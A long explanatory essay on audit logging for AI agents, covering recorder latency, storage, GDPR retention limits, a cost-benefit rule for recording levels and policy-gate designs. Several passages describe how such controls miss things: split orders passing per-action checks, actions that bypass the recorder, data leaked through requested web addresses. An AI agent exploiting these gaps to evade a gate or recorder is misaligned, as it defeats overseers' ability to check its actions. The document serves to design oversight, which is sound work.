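A recorder slows an agent down only if the agent has to wait for it. Nian and colleagues measured this delay for Aegis, a policy gate they built. Aegis stops each tool call before it runs, extracts its text, checks that against the rules and produces a signed, hash-chained record. Over 1,000 consecutive calls, the median delay was 8.3 milliseconds. The delay exceeded 14.7 ms for 5% of calls and 23.1 ms for 1%. A language model typically takes 1 to 30 seconds per response, so a thirty-step task would take at least half a minute, and the gate would add about a quarter of a second.

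Nian and colleagues do not mention waiting until the record is safely on disk when they list what the 8.3 ms includes. That wait can be longer than everything else. Beshane (2026), in *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System*, tested a prototype that checks a request against a rule and signs a receipt for the decision. In its fast mode, the program continues as soon as it has passed the record to the operating system, which may still hold it only in memory. In its safe modes, it waits until the operating system reports that the record is in storage. On an Apple M4 Pro with four parallel workers and 2,048-byte requests, the median delay was 0.14 ms in the fast mode and 16.0 ms in the safe ones. Capacity fell from about 27,000 requests a second to about 242. Adding workers did not help, because the program writes its records in strict order. With eight workers, the median delay rose to about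 32 ms.

In the fast mode, which skips the wait, a computer crash just after the agent issues the order in step 9 can leave the company with no record of it. The safe mode would be fast enough for most companies, since agents that take 3,000 steps a day take one about every 29 seconds. But Beshane tested a single machine with one simple rule and no network, so a real system would be slower.

Overheads expressed as percentages can be misleading. *Proof of Execution* (2026), a design for verifying agents' actions as they run, adds a roughly constant 2.7 ms to each run. That is 65.9% of the time for the smallest test task and 4.4% for large batches.

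Judging an action takes much longer than recording it. In LatentRiskBench, the language model that reconstructs the situation before deciding whether an action breaks policy took a median of 430 ms per action. The slowest 5% of judgments took at least 1.9 seconds, and the estimated cost was $0.0028 per action. These figures cover judging the action, not logging it. Cong and colleagues ran the judgments offline, on runs that had already finished, so they did not test the delay in a live agent.

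### Storage and outside copies

Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, measured a recorder that stores each action in named fields and protects the entries with hashes. It used 512 bytes per event, compared with 272 for a plain log without protection, and added a median of about 48 microseconds. The tests used up to 10,000 simulated events on one computer. At 512 bytes each, a million events would take up about half a gigabyte.

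*Proof of Execution* reports that a run of eight events compresses to about 1.1 kilobytes, so storing 10,000 runs a day for 30 days each takes about 330 megabytes. This figure leaves out most of what the agent read. Keeping those inputs as well can increase the total 10 to 100 times, to roughly 3 to 33 gigabytes, which would still fit on an ordinary laptop.

Storage grows faster if the company saves the model's whole prompt at every step, because each prompt repeats the earlier steps. If each of thirty steps adds 4 kilobytes, the last prompt contains 120 kilobytes, but all thirty prompts together contain 1,860, more than fifteen times as much. *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026) presents a research tool that saves the whole prompt at every step, along with every tool call and every change to files or memory, so that researchers can see exactly what information the agent had.

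*The Hidden Footprint* (2026), a proposal for measuring the data that agent runs leave on disk, sorts that data into the model's outputs, tool replies, intermediate files such as snapshots, and duplicates. These categories help separate evidence from repetition. The company generally cannot regenerate the model's outputs and may be unable to get a tool's reply again, but it can usually drop duplicates without losing evidence.

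Protecting records through an outside system can cost far more than the disk space to store them. Agent Flight Recorder can publish a hash for each batch of events on a blockchain, a public ledger that many independent computers maintain. With 100 events per batch, Bindschaedler and colleagues estimate a cost of $6,885 per 100,000 events on the main Ethereum blockchain and $2.30 on a cheaper network built on top of it. They measured the computing work in 100 transactions on a test network but assumed the fees and exchange rate, so the dollar amounts are only illustrative. Smaller batches give an intruder less time to rewrite entries before the hash is public. At one event per second, reducing the batch size from 100 events to ten shortens that time from 100 seconds to 10 but costs ten times as much. A company that already agrees with its suppliers on a neutral timestamp service may not need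 a blockchain.

### Review

When a log records everything, someone still has to find the few entries that matter. Bindschaedler and colleagues planted failures in simulated logs, then searched for the cause. A text search for the safety check on a destructive command returned 79 matches, only one of them correct. A text search for the delegation behind the command returned 13, again with one correct. Searches by named field returned only the correct entries. The researchers designed both the failures and the searches, so the difference may be smaller in practice. *AGENTOPS05-BP03 Implement structured logging and comprehensive audit trails*, a guide from Amazon Web Services, recommends fixed fields because free text is hard to query at scale.

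A badly organised log becomes harder to search as it grows, but good organisation lets a log grow a good deal before searching becomes difficult. This weakens the objection that too many records bury the important ones, though only when someone is searching for something specific. Someone who does not know what went wrong still has to read through the log.

If people reviewed every action, at 3,000 steps a day and one minute per step, they would need about 18,000 hours a year, or roughly ten full-time jobs. The model in LatentRiskBench would review the same steps for about $3,000, but it wrongly flagged 2.5% of harmless actions in the audit of a real marketing agent. At that rate, people would have to check about 27,000 false alarms a year.

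### Personal data in logs

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) allows a company to hold only the personal data it needs for a stated purpose (data minimisation), and to keep that data in identifiable form only as long as the purpose requires (storage limitation). *Faults and Pitfalls in Implementing the Right to be Forgotten* (2026) points out that logging counts as data processing under the GDPR, so these limits apply to logs too. According to the paper, companies tend to store every log because logs are cheap and may later help prove compliance. It cites a 2022 case in which Belgian regulators reprimanded an organisation for logging too much information about people's deletion requests.

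Even the purchasing agent handles personal data, such as the names of the employee who made the request and the supplier's contact person. Minimisation does not require the company to remove every name. The record needs the name of a manager who approved an order so that someone can check whether she had the authority to approve it. Keeping a copy of an employee's whole mailbox because the agent once searched it for a purchase request would be much harder to justify.

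People can also ask a company to erase their data, but this right has exceptions, including legal obligations and legal claims. A provider that must keep logs for six months under the AI Act can use the legal obligation exception during that time. Article 12 doesn't cover the purchasing company, so it would more likely have to explain why it needs an entry for a possible claim. *Runtime Compliance Verification for AI Agents* (2026), which turns parts of the GDPR into rules that a program can check, suggests exceptions for legal obligation, audit, fraud prevention and security. Only legal obligation is on the GDPR's own list, so a general wish to audit may not be enough to refuse erasure.

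The paper's rule on erasure also shows how easy it is to overlook a log. The rule forbids any event after an erasure request from disclosing the person's data. A system could follow this rule while its log still held everything the agent had recorded about that person before the request. In the paper's example, the entry for the request itself contains the customer's email address.

Data is especially hard to erase from a log designed to reveal any change, because deleting an entry breaks the hash chain. *Separating Disclosure from Authorization* (2026) observes that agent governance systems therefore gather a company's most strictly regulated data in the part that is hardest to alter.

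One solution is to keep the contents outside the chain. Agent Flight Recorder chains only short entries with details such as the tool, the time and a hash of the contents, and it encrypts the contents and stores them separately. The company can then delete the contents without breaking the chain. It can also destroy the encryption key, which helps if copies of the data exist elsewhere. But destroying only an event's key achieves little, because the software can recompute it from the key for the whole batch. Bindschaedler and colleagues say the company must destroy or replace the batch key. The company would also have to deal with the master key that generates the batch keys. The researchers do not claim that this satisfies the GDPR, partly because the remaining entries may still point to a person.

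### Hashes and redacted summaries

A company can also store hashes in place of sensitive values from the start. *Mandato* (2026), a design for checking agents' actions against signed mandates, does this in its log as a form of data minimisation. The original values must be kept somewhere else if anyone is to check them later.

Beshane warns that hashing does not hide a value that has few possibilities. A century contains about 36,500 dates of birth, and an ordinary computer can hash all of them almost instantly and see which one matches. To prevent this, the company can add a long random text, called a salt, to each value before hashing it. Outsiders then cannot test their guesses. But the company must keep the salt to prove later what the value was, and with the salt it can test guesses itself. If it destroys the salt to make the hash anonymous, the hash no longer proves anything about the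 value.

EU law is unsettled on when hashing or encrypting personal data makes it anonymous. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data-protection authorities, published the final version of its *Guidelines on processing of personal data through blockchain technologies* (2026) in July. In the 2025 draft, the board had cautioned against putting personal data directly on a blockchain, even in hashed or encrypted form, according to FullyCrypto's *European Data Protection Board Issues Blockchain GDPR Guidelines*. The law firm Slaughter and May, in *EDPB finalises guidelines on GDPR and blockchain*, considers that the final version confirms the board's approach but gives too little guidance on when hashed or encrypted data is anonymous. The board's separate guidelines on anonymisation were still a draft in August, according to Gornitzky's *EDPB Publishes New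 Guidance on Blockchain, Anonymisation and Web Scraping for AI* (2026). Until this is clearer, a company would be wise to treat the hash of someone's personal data as personal data for as long as it can connect the hash to that person.

Redaction removes data permanently. AWS recommends redacting data before it reaches the log, because otherwise each person who later reads the log would create a data-protection problem. But a filter cannot distinguish the names that will matter later from the rest. If it removes the supplier's contact person from step 9, the company can no longer say who confirmed the order. Nian and colleagues concede that they have not established which privacy measures leave enough detail for an audit.

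### A store that holds everything

A complete log is an attractive target for intruders. The purchasing company keeps its prices in the contract database, its requests in email and its orders in the ordering system, and each system has its own login. A log of everything would put copies of all three in one place. It might also contain passwords, which an intruder could use to enter other systems. AWS warns against leaving passwords in agents' reasoning.

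Encryption protects the log from a thief who doesn't have the key, but *Separating Disclosure from Authorization* points out that the party under audit usually holds the key. Agent Flight Recorder uses a separate key for each event, so an auditor who investigates three events out of a thousand can receive three keys and read only those events. None of these studies estimates how likely a theft is or what it would cost, so each company would have to estimate both from the data in its log.

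### The case for recording everything

Despite these costs, *Right to History* (2026) argues that people should be entitled to a tamper-evident record of every action an agent takes on their own hardware. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) asks developers to build software that captures inputs, tool calls, outputs and reasoning, but lets the organisations that use agents fit the logging to their circumstances. This is a different demand, because a company can buy software that can record everything and still decide what to keep.

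The argument for keeping everything in full has three premises:

1. Writing a record is cheap.
2. Nobody can tell in advance which actions will matter.
3. Gaps in a log make people suspect that the company is hiding something.

The measurements support the first premise for short entries, which take microseconds to write and about half a kilobyte each to store. They do not support it for full contents, because the main burden there is protecting the personal data and trade secrets they contain. Companies may store logs they do not need partly because writing them is so easy.

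The second premise, the hindsight argument, supports a brief entry for every action. It may also justify keeping the contents for a time, but not indefinitely, since most disputes about routine purchases probably come up within months. The finance department, for example, noticed the $9,600 at the end of the same month.

The suspicion in the third premise is reasonable if the company can choose what to delete after it learns of a dispute, but much weaker if the company wrote its capture policy beforehand and applied it to every agent. For example, if the log has an entry for step 3 without its contents, and the policy is to delete search results after 90 days, the supplier has little reason to suspect anything. Promising a complete log can also create more suspicion than it prevents, because no recorder is certain to capture every action. Bindschaedler and colleagues explicitly exclude completeness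 from their goals, since an action that bypasses the recorder leaves no entry.

The case for full records is strongest when the same person owns the computer, uses the agent and reads the log. Most privacy objections then disappear, except those about other people's data, such as emails sent to the user. In a company, employees may reasonably see a complete log of their agents' actions as a record of what they themselves do. Shi and DiFranzo reject maximal logging for reasons like these, and add that an exhaustive log can still be unintelligible to the user or inaccessible to the people an action affected.

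### Ways to keep less

The simplest compromise is to keep a short entry for every action and a full evidentiary record for the few significant ones. If the order in step 9 depended on one price from the catalogue search, the company can copy that price into the record of the order and discard the other results.

Sampling is more limited. If a company keeps the contents of a random 10% of steps, it can estimate how often its agents misread a contract. But a particular disputed step has a 90% chance of being missing, and the chance that the company kept both step 9 and step 10 is only 1%. Sampling whole tasks would at least keep related steps together. Cong and colleagues suggest a better use for sampling, in which a company could judge actions with outside effects before they happen, and judge less risky internal ones later or only in samples. This would save on review without losing the underlying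 records.

A company can also delete minor records sooner. AWS recommends keeping records for debugging for 7 to 14 days, operational logs for 30 to 90 days, and compliance logs for one to seven years. For a high-risk system, the period for operational logs would be shorter than the AI Act's six-month minimum. Separate periods can also leave gaps in the evidence. If the company deletes the record of the contract in step 4 after 90 days but keeps the record of the order in step 9 for seven years, nobody will be able to trace the order's price in a dispute in the second year. To avoid this, the software could keep the records of earlier steps longer whenever an important action relies on them.

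Shi and DiFranzo propose setting retention periods by type of action and preserving relevant records when a dispute begins. They are concerned that an affected person may need time to discover what happened. The company would have to suspend automatic deletion as soon as it learned of a complaint.

Their proposal to give each reader a separate view limits the personal data each one sees. They list overbroad logging among the risks of agents and recommend limiting purpose, access and retention together. Access limits alone reduce the number of people who read the log, but a thief who gets past them can still read everything in it.

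### A rule with three levels

A company needs some way to decide how much to keep of each action. One rule is to keep a record when the chance that someone will need it, multiplied by the loss it would avert, exceeds its cost. With several recording levels, the company should apply this to each increase in detail:

chance of need × extra loss averted > extra cost

Suppose the purchasing company has three levels of record. The lowest is a line with a fingerprint. The middle level also keeps the contents of the call and the reply for 90 days. The highest adds the authority, the policy decision and the other elements of an evidentiary record, with an outside witness, for seven years. The table applies the rule to three steps. All its numbers are assumptions, and the costs include a share of review and of the harm from a possible leak.

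| Step | Chance of need | Line | Contents for 90 days | Full record for seven years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3. Searches the catalogue | 1 in 10,000 | Averts $100, worth $0.01; costs $0.001: keep | Averts $50 more, worth $0.005; costs $0.01: no | Averts $50 more, worth $0.005; costs $0.50: no |
| 4. Reads the confidential contract | 1 in 1,000 | Averts $500, worth $0.50; costs $0.001: keep | Averts $400 more, worth $0.40; costs $0.10: keep | Averts $100 more, worth $0.10; costs $0.50: no |
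| 9. Issues an order for $4,800 | 1 in 200 | Averts $1,000, worth $5; costs $0.001: keep | Averts $800 more, worth $4; costs $0.02: keep | Averts $1,000 more, worth $5; costs $0.50: keep |

Each of the three steps gets a different level of recording. If the company could only record a step in full or not at all, it would either lose the contract's contents or pay for full records it does not need.

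The contract shows why the company should compare the cost and benefit of each increase in detail rather than the totals. A full record of step 4 would cost about $0.60 and have an expected benefit of $1.00, from a 1 in 1,000 chance of averting a $1,000 loss. But the last increase in detail accounts for $0.50 of that cost and only $0.10 of the benefit.

The result for the contract also assumes that the database overwrites old versions. If it keeps them, a second copy might avert only $50 more in losses, an expected saving of $0.05, and the company should keep only the line. For the catalogue search, recording the contents breaks even once the chance of needing them reaches 1 in 5,000, twice the assumed figure. Few companies know the chance of such a rare event that precisely, so in borderline cases the rule is mostly useful for identifying which assumption to examine.

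### Where the rule fails

The rule is weakest for rare disasters, because a company has no records that show whether its chance of averting one is one in a million or one in a billion. A one-in-a-million chance of averting a $50 million loss is worth $50, more than any of the costs in the table. A one-in-a-billion chance is worth five cents.

The rule also treats steps as independent. A full record of step 9 may be worth little if the company has deleted the request from step 1, and the request may matter only because of the order. Applying the rule to whole tasks, or to a significant action together with the steps it relied on, would be more realistic. Legal duties also limit the rule, since the AI Act can require a log that the rule would leave out, and the GDPR can forbid a log that the rule would keep.

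The most serious problem is that the company pays for the record while somebody else may bear the loss. The note in step 5, for example, wrongly says that a small supplier delivers late. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that a record of the note's source would save the supplier $5,000, the record is worth $5, and the company should keep it if it costs ten cents. But if the company counts only its own losses, the record is worth nothing to it, or less than nothing if it would help the supplier win a claim. Shi and DiFranzo describe a similar imbalance, in which the operator gains from not watching each step and the people affected have to prove the errors.

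A company that considers only its own losses may also keep too much. If thieves steal the log, much of the harm falls on the employees and customers whose data it contains, so the company will underestimate the risk of storing that data. It may then keep a customer's full correspondence because it could be useful one day, and delete the note that caused a supplier to lose its business.

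## How a policy gate decides what is recorded

Once a company has decided how much to record, it needs software to apply that decision to each action. This is usually the policy gate, whose settings determine which actions leave evidence, even when those settings differ from the company's written policy.

### From request to record

Suppose the purchasing agent tries to open an unapproved supplier's portal, as in step 7. A gate typically handles such a request in five stages:

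1. The agent requests the action in a structured form that names the tool and its parameters, such as the portal's address.
2. The gate classifies the request. *AgentTrust* (2026), a design for intercepting agents' tool calls, has ten named types, including file deletion, network request and database query, and an eleventh for anything unknown.
3. The gate checks the request against its rules, using facts from other systems as well. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) includes the delegation chain, the value of the action, whether anyone can undo it, and whether the instruction came from the user or from something the agent had read.
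4. The gate allows the action, refuses it or refers it to a person.
5. The gate records its decision, even if the action does not go ahead.

Knowing where the instruction came from would be especially useful in step 7, because the company should correct the catalogue if the portal's address came from an old entry, or talk to the employee if an employee supplied it.

Some gates have more than three outcomes. *AgentTrust* can let an action through with a warning, and *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* includes outcomes that pause the agent, narrow its permissions or change the details of the action. A gate that changes an action should record both versions. If it cuts an order from 100 chairs to 50, a record of only the smaller order would not show that the agent tried to order 100.

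### Permission in exchange for proof

In Salfeld-Nebgen's design, an agent must collect signed statements before it takes a high-risk action. To deploy new software, for example, the agent first declares its intent to the gate. The gate issues a random identifier for that one request and lists the statements it requires from the test system, the code-review system and the security scanner.

The agent then requests a statement from each of the three systems. Each system checks one condition and signs a message that contains the facts it found, its own name, the request identifier and an expiry time. The agent delivers these messages but cannot forge or alter them, because it does not have the signing keys.

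Before it looks at the facts, the gate checks that every signature is valid, that every message carries the right identifier, that none has expired and that none is missing. If any of these checks fails, it refuses. It then applies a fixed rule, which permits the deployment only if:

- all tests passed, and they exercised at least 80% of the code;
- at least two reviewers approved the code, and no review comments remain unresolved;
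- the security scan found no vulnerabilities rated critical or high.

In Salfeld-Nebgen's example, the tests passed and exercised 94.2% of the code. If only one reviewer had approved the code, the gate would still have refused it, because refusal is the default and good test results cannot make up for a missing review.

The identifier prevents the agent from using statements from one deployment to support another. However, the test system's statement in the example doesn't name the software version it tested. An auditor would want that too, to check whether the agent changed the code after the tests. The expiry time limits this problem but doesn't remove it. Salfeld-Nebgen acknowledges that facts can change while a statement is still valid, and suggests short validity periods or another check just before the action.

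If the rule permits the deployment, the gate either carries it out or gives the agent a signed permission for this action only. It adds the decision and the original statements to a hash-chained log. An outsider can later check the signatures and apply the rule again. The record takes little extra work because the gate already has to collect most of the evidence to make its decision.

A completed action also produces a signed receipt, which rules for later actions can require. In a medical example, the gate allows a prescription for a transferred patient only if there is a receipt for the release of her medical records.

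### The list of governed actions

Only actions the company has designated go through this procedure. The agent could spend a day reading files, rejecting designs and rewriting code, and the gate's log would contain a single entry, for the deployment. If the purchasing company designated only order placement, it would have good records of steps 9 and 10 but none of the contract, the note or the handover to the second agent. The list of designated actions would in effect define which actions the company treats as significant, even if nobody had written it for that purpose.

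The log may also miss some attempts at governed actions, because the gate adds an entry only when it makes a decision. If the agent declares a plan to deploy, is told that it needs two reviewers and goes no further, the design doesn't call for an entry. An investigator might be as interested in this attempt as in the refusal in step 7. The gate could easily record the declaration too.

Salfeld-Nebgen suggests combining his design with an ordinary gate that intercepts all tool calls. The ordinary gate could write a short line for every action, while the stricter procedure produced full records of the designated high-risk ones. If the company left an action off the high-risk list, it would lose some detail but still have a short record. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* already places its gate in front of every tool and requires a record of every decision.

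### Approval and recording

The list of actions to record can be much longer than the list of actions that need a person's approval, because recording an action interrupts nobody. In step 9, for example, an order for $4,800 needs no approval under the company's rules but should leave a full record.

Fatouros, Makridis and colleagues (2026) separate the two decisions in *An Organization-Scoped LLM Agent Runtime Architecture for Regulated Cybersecurity Operations*. They propose software for agents that help financial companies' security teams, and sort the agents' actions into three tiers.

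| Tier | Typical actions | What a person must do | Logged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Lookups, summaries and other reversible work | Nothing | Yes |
| 2 | Actions of medium impact, such as drafting a notice to a regulator | Countersign | Yes |
| 3 | Severe or hard-to-reverse actions, or ones that affect customers | Approve by name and give a reason | Yes |

The log also covers every prompt, retrieval of information and refused request for access. Fatouros and colleagues have not yet tested the design in operation. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) similarly describes a system that lets agents search the web and read files without approval but logs these actions. For actions in the middle tier, the system notifies the user and allows a short time, such as 30 seconds, to cancel.

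Other systems have approval rules that would work badly as rules for what to record. *SemaClaw* (2026), a design for personal agents, requires the user's consent each time the agent uses an external tool, but not when it sends work to another agent. This seems reasonable for consent, but a company that recorded only the actions needing consent would have no record of the handover in step 6.

*Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026) has a similar exemption. Of the 69 tools in its test set, 44 only read the user's own data, and the software skips its usual checks when the agent uses them. The paper's rationale is that reading this data does no harm unless the agent then writes or sends something, which the software does check. If the exemption also applied to records, the company would have no evidence that the agent had read the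 confidential contract in step 4 before a price leaked.

Which actions need approval also varies between products and users. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) compares 15 systems that ask for approval. It reports that Claude Code asks before every command, while Codex asks only when a command would leave its sandbox. Some products also let users write their own rules for what to allow. If records depended on these prompts, an employee who was tired of them could turn them off, and the company would lose its evidence.

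Records of minor actions can also help people decide about major ones. In an experiment in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026), participants who saw a conventional approval prompt approved 66 of 120 unsafe requests. Participants who saw a chronological log of the earlier steps approved 39 of 120, and those who saw the same facts in a display designed to highlight the consequences approved 29. Most of the improvement came from showing the earlier steps at all, and the further drop from 39 to 29 could be due to chance. A small drawback was that approvals of harmless requests fell from 91.7% with the conventional prompt to 85.8% with the display that highlighted consequences.

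### Lists, scores and unknown actions

A company can write its rules in several ways. Brömme proposes a capture policy with three classes. The mandatory class is a fixed list that includes:

- approvals and rejected approvals;
- privileged tool calls and access to external systems;
- policy exceptions and security-relevant decisions;
- changes to important files and other work products;
- communication about incidents;
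- audit findings and what managers do about them.

The risk-based class adds unusual or high-impact events, such as repeated failed tool calls, conflicting recommendations or a departure from the normal workflow. Finally, a component that Brömme calls the historian can nominate discussions and reasons that may become relevant later.

In the purchasing case, the mandatory class covers steps 7, 9 and 10 if the agent reaches the suppliers through external systems. It covers the note in step 5 only if the company considers the agent's memory important. The company would therefore have to say which tools are privileged and which files are important before a gate could apply the list.

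*Policy Cards* (Mavračić, 2025) proposes a more exact format. A policy card is a machine-readable file of rules that allow an action, deny it or require escalation to a person. The paper's example card for a bank's payments agent requires escalation if a payment has a risk score of 0.70 or more, or for other reasons such as a first payment of 1,000 or more to a new recipient. The agent may pay without asking if the score is below 0.70, the amount is at most 2,000, the recipient is not new and several other checks pass. The card denies any payment that matches a sanctions list.

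A separate section of the card specifies which events to log, which fields to keep and how long to keep them. The payments agent's log keeps the amount, the rule that applied and the results of several checks for 90 days. A payment with a score of 0.69 therefore goes ahead without human review, but the log keeps the same fields for it as for a payment with a score of 0.70. This is a good arrangement because an error in the score would affect who reviewed the payment but not whether anyone could investigate it.

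Exact rules can still have gaps. A payment of 2,500 to a familiar recipient, with a low risk score and no other warning signs, is too large for the rule that allows payments but meets none of the conditions for escalation or denial. The printed rules also don't cover a payment of 500 to a new recipient. Mavračić prints only a selection, so the full card may cover both cases, but any gate needs a default for requests that match no rule.

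Mohsenzadegan, Tavakkoli and Kyamakya (2026), in *VeriWeave Govern*, make this default explicit. Their gate receives a request x, which contains the agent's identity, the operation, its target, its purpose, the circumstances, the supporting evidence and the time. It makes its decision D(x) as follows:

D(x) = deny, if any matching rule denies the request

D(x) = review, if no rule denies it but a matching rule requires review, required evidence is missing, or no rule matches

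D(x) = allow, otherwise

A prohibition overrides other rules regardless of their order, and the gate sends unknown actions to a person. It records every outcome and the version of the rules it applied. Evidence has to be of the right type, so other supporting documents cannot replace a missing change approval, however many there are.

Mohsenzadegan and colleagues tested the gate on 60,000 artificial cases, and it allowed none that it should have stopped. It wrongly allowed about 13% of the cases when they removed the default for unknown actions, and about 29% without the evidence requirement. They built the test around the situations the gate was designed for, so these figures show that each part prevents some wrong approvals, but not how often it would matter in a real company.

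In a smaller test, two people independently judged 150 invented cases based on EU and Austrian law, and agreed on all of them. The gate again allowed nothing they would have stopped, but it sent for review 30 of the 80 cases they would have allowed. Mohsenzadegan and colleagues warn that too many reviews may lead people to bypass the gate or approve requests mechanically. They recommend first running the gate in "shadow mode", in which it records its decisions without enforcing them, so that the company can correct the rules.

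### Requirements that a gate cannot enforce

Some requirements do not suit a gate, however carefully someone writes them. Koch and Wellbrock propose a test with four yes-or-no questions about a requirement r:

- Observability, O(r): can the software see the relevant event before or as it happens?
- Decidability, D(r): is the rule clear enough for software to apply?
- Timeliness, T(r): can the software step in early enough to reduce the risk without defeating the task?
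- Attestability, A(r): can someone later reconstruct from the records whether the agent met the requirement?

A requirement is a candidate for the gate if the first three answers are yes:

runtime candidate(r) ⇐ O(r) ∧ D(r) ∧ T(r)

If at least one of those answers is no but the fourth is yes, the company should rely mainly on checking the records afterwards:

assurance-first(r) ⇐ A(r) ∧ ¬(O(r) ∧ D(r) ∧ T(r))

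The symbol ∧ means "and", ¬ means "not", and the arrow means that the condition on the right is enough for the classification on the left. Koch and Wellbrock add two classes. If the relevant facts are unavailable both during the run and afterwards, the company has to address the requirement when it designs the system. If the requirement depends on contested values or context, people have to judge it.

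The approved-supplier rule is suitable for a gate because the software can quickly check the supplier against a list before the order goes out. A requirement to rank suppliers fairly is not, because people disagree about what is fair. Koch and Wellbrock assign it to human judgement, with an audit afterwards. They also describe an overly strict gate, where a rule against all suppliers outside the catalogue blocks a legitimate emergency purchase.

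The capture policy has to cover more than the gate's rules. Records matter most for the requirements that the gate cannot enforce, since nothing else will reveal a violation. A company that recorded only what its gate needed to check would keep the supplier's name and the amount of each order, but nothing that showed how the agent had compared the suppliers.

The first formula also leaves out attestability. A gate could stop every order to an unapproved supplier and still leave the company unable to prove it. Companies should ask the fourth question about every requirement, even those that pass the other three. The answers will often be debatable, and Koch and Wellbrock have not yet tested whether different people would give the same ones.

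### Wrong labels and new tools

A gate that misclassifies an action applies the wrong rules to it and may record too little. An agent can leak confidential data just by reading a web page, because whoever runs the website receives any data the agent puts in the address it requests. *Least-Privilege Auditing* therefore keeps its web-page tool under full checks, although it exempts the tools that read only the user's data. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a gate that runs on a separate computer from the agent, can restrict such a tool to a list of permitted addresses. Both precautions depend on someone noticing the danger in advance. If the gate recorded a short line for every action, whatever its class, a misclassified action would at least appear in the record.

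New tools are a more frequent problem, since a company may connect its agent to another service at any time. By default, *aiAuthZ* refuses any tool its policy does not mention, while *VeriWeave Govern* sends the request to a person for review. If reviewers keep seeing the same unknown action, that is a sign that the rules need extending.

*Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* (Oswal and Cadeddu, 2026) describes a gate that uses refusals to find actions that still need definitions. The gate refuses an undefined action and lists it for an operator. Once the operator defines the action, the gate can apply rules to it. The list has one row for each type of action in each organisation, however often the agent tries it, because an agent stuck in a loop could otherwise fill the database. Each row contains the names of the action's parameters but not their values, since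 nobody has yet determined which values are safe to keep.

This protects confidential data but leaves less evidence. If the portal in step 7 required a tool that nobody had defined, the list would show that an agent had tried to use the tool with a web address, but not which address. The company could add a separate line for each attempt that records the time and the task but not the values.

Definitions also change. If "issue order" includes only new orders this year but also includes cancellations next year, an old record will be hard to interpret. Oswal and Cadeddu keep every version of a definition and link each record to the version that applied.

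### A forbidden goal in permitted steps

Salfeld-Nebgen concedes that a gate evaluating each action separately can approve every part of a harmful plan. Kaptein and colleagues address this with rules that apply to the whole sequence of actions. Salfeld-Nebgen's receipts help when a later action requires an earlier one, as with the transferred patient, but not with split orders, where the problem is that an earlier order exists and the agent has no reason to mention it.

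His design could handle split orders by requiring one more signed statement before each order, in which the ordering system reports how much the company has already ordered from that supplier that day. The system would report zero in step 9 and $4,800 in step 10, an hour later, so the gate would refer the second order to a person.

If the statements were valid for five minutes and the agent requested both orders within that time, both statements could correctly show a total of zero and both orders would pass. To prevent this, the ordering system would have to check the total again as it placed each order. Salfeld-Nebgen recommends this kind of last-moment check for facts that change abruptly.

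### Who sets the line

The company that operates an agent usually decides what its gate records, and it may prefer not to record things that could embarrass it. Mavračić addresses this by dividing the work. Compliance staff write the policy card, engineers make the agent conform to it, and any change creates a new version that needs its own approval. Mohsenzadegan and colleagues suggest running old cases through new rules before adopting them, to see which decisions would change. This would also show which records would disappear.

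Zhao and colleagues consider a claim about an agent auditable only if it names the policy and its version, the actions and period it covers, the records needed and who writes them, and the rule for reaching a verdict. "Our agent follows the purchasing rules" fails this test. "Every order above $5,000 in March had a manager's approval" could pass if the company also named the policy, the records and who writes them. A reader would notice that it doesn't cover smaller orders, such as two for $4,800. *Proof-Carrying Agent Actions* (2026) adds that a system should disclose where it can stop actions and where it only observes them.

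These replies make a self-serving policy visible but do not prevent one. A company can openly adopt a narrow policy, get its own compliance staff to approve it and follow it perfectly. Salfeld-Nebgen says that his model enforces whatever policy it receives and that the organisation is responsible for choosing the right one. A large customer could insist on better records in its contract, but most outsiders could not.

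Whoever nominates events as relevant has a less visible form of the same power. If Brömme's historian never nominates discussions in which an agent questioned an instruction, the archive will make it look as if no agent ever did. Brömme recognises this danger and wants each classification to be a separate signed record that includes the reason and the policy behind it. For events that the historian considers unimportant, he suggests sampling, monitoring or storing a joint fingerprint of many classifications. He also places the historian outside the department whose agents it observes.

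Sampling can work only if the rejected events still exist when someone checks them, so the company would have to keep their contents for a while, even though the historian had judged them unimportant. The people or agents who check can also be wrong, and Brömme leaves open whether auditing them too would solve the problem or only move it.

### A capture policy for the purchasing agent

The following example policy uses the three recording levels from the cost comparison: the company keeps a line, the contents for 90 days, or a full record for seven years.

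1. The gate writes one line for every action, including refused and failed ones.
2. It keeps the contents for 90 days when the agent reads confidential data or hands work to another agent. It keeps each memory note, with its source, until 90 days after the agent stops using the note.
3. It makes a full evidentiary record of every order, cancellation and change to the supplier list, every approval or rejection by a person, and every refusal under a purchasing rule.
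4. It keeps whatever an order relied on, such as the employee's request and the contract price, for as long as the record of the order.
5. It refuses any tool that no rule names, and adds the names of the tool's parameters to the line.
6. When anyone complains, the company stops deleting related records.
7. The finance department must approve changes to this policy, and each record names the version in force. For one in a hundred of the remaining actions, chosen at random, the gate keeps the contents for 90 days so that finance can check whether a line was enough.

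The policy leaves out the agent's planning in step 2, any draft the agent does not save, and most catalogue results. Without those results, the company could not later show whether a cheaper product was available. If the agent compares suppliers and then buys nothing, the company keeps the comparison for only 90 days. If a supplier complains in the fifth month, only a one-line entry will remain.

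The fourth clause is the hardest to carry out, because the software has to identify what an order relied on. It can link the order to a contract the agent cites, but it may miss a note about late deliveries that led the agent to ignore a supplier if the agent doesn't mention the note. The policy also doesn't help if an employee lets a private agent order through a supplier's website, because that order never reaches the company's gate.

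## How missing records are found, and what the incidents of 2026 showed

If an employee's private agent orders goods through a supplier's website, the order is missing from the purchasing company's log. The log still passes every hash-chain check because nobody has altered or deleted an entry. The company will probably learn of the order when the supplier's invoice arrives. Apart from gaps in entry numbering, a log rarely contains any sign that an entry is missing, so someone has to compare it with another source.

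### The coverage ratio

Nobody can calculate a log's coverage, the share of policy-relevant actions it contains, without knowing how many such actions there were. Brömme therefore uses an expected total in place of the true one:

C = M ÷ N_expected

N_expected is the number of events that should have left a record under a capture policy, a workflow specification or a rule of the policy gate. M is the number of those events with at least one valid record.

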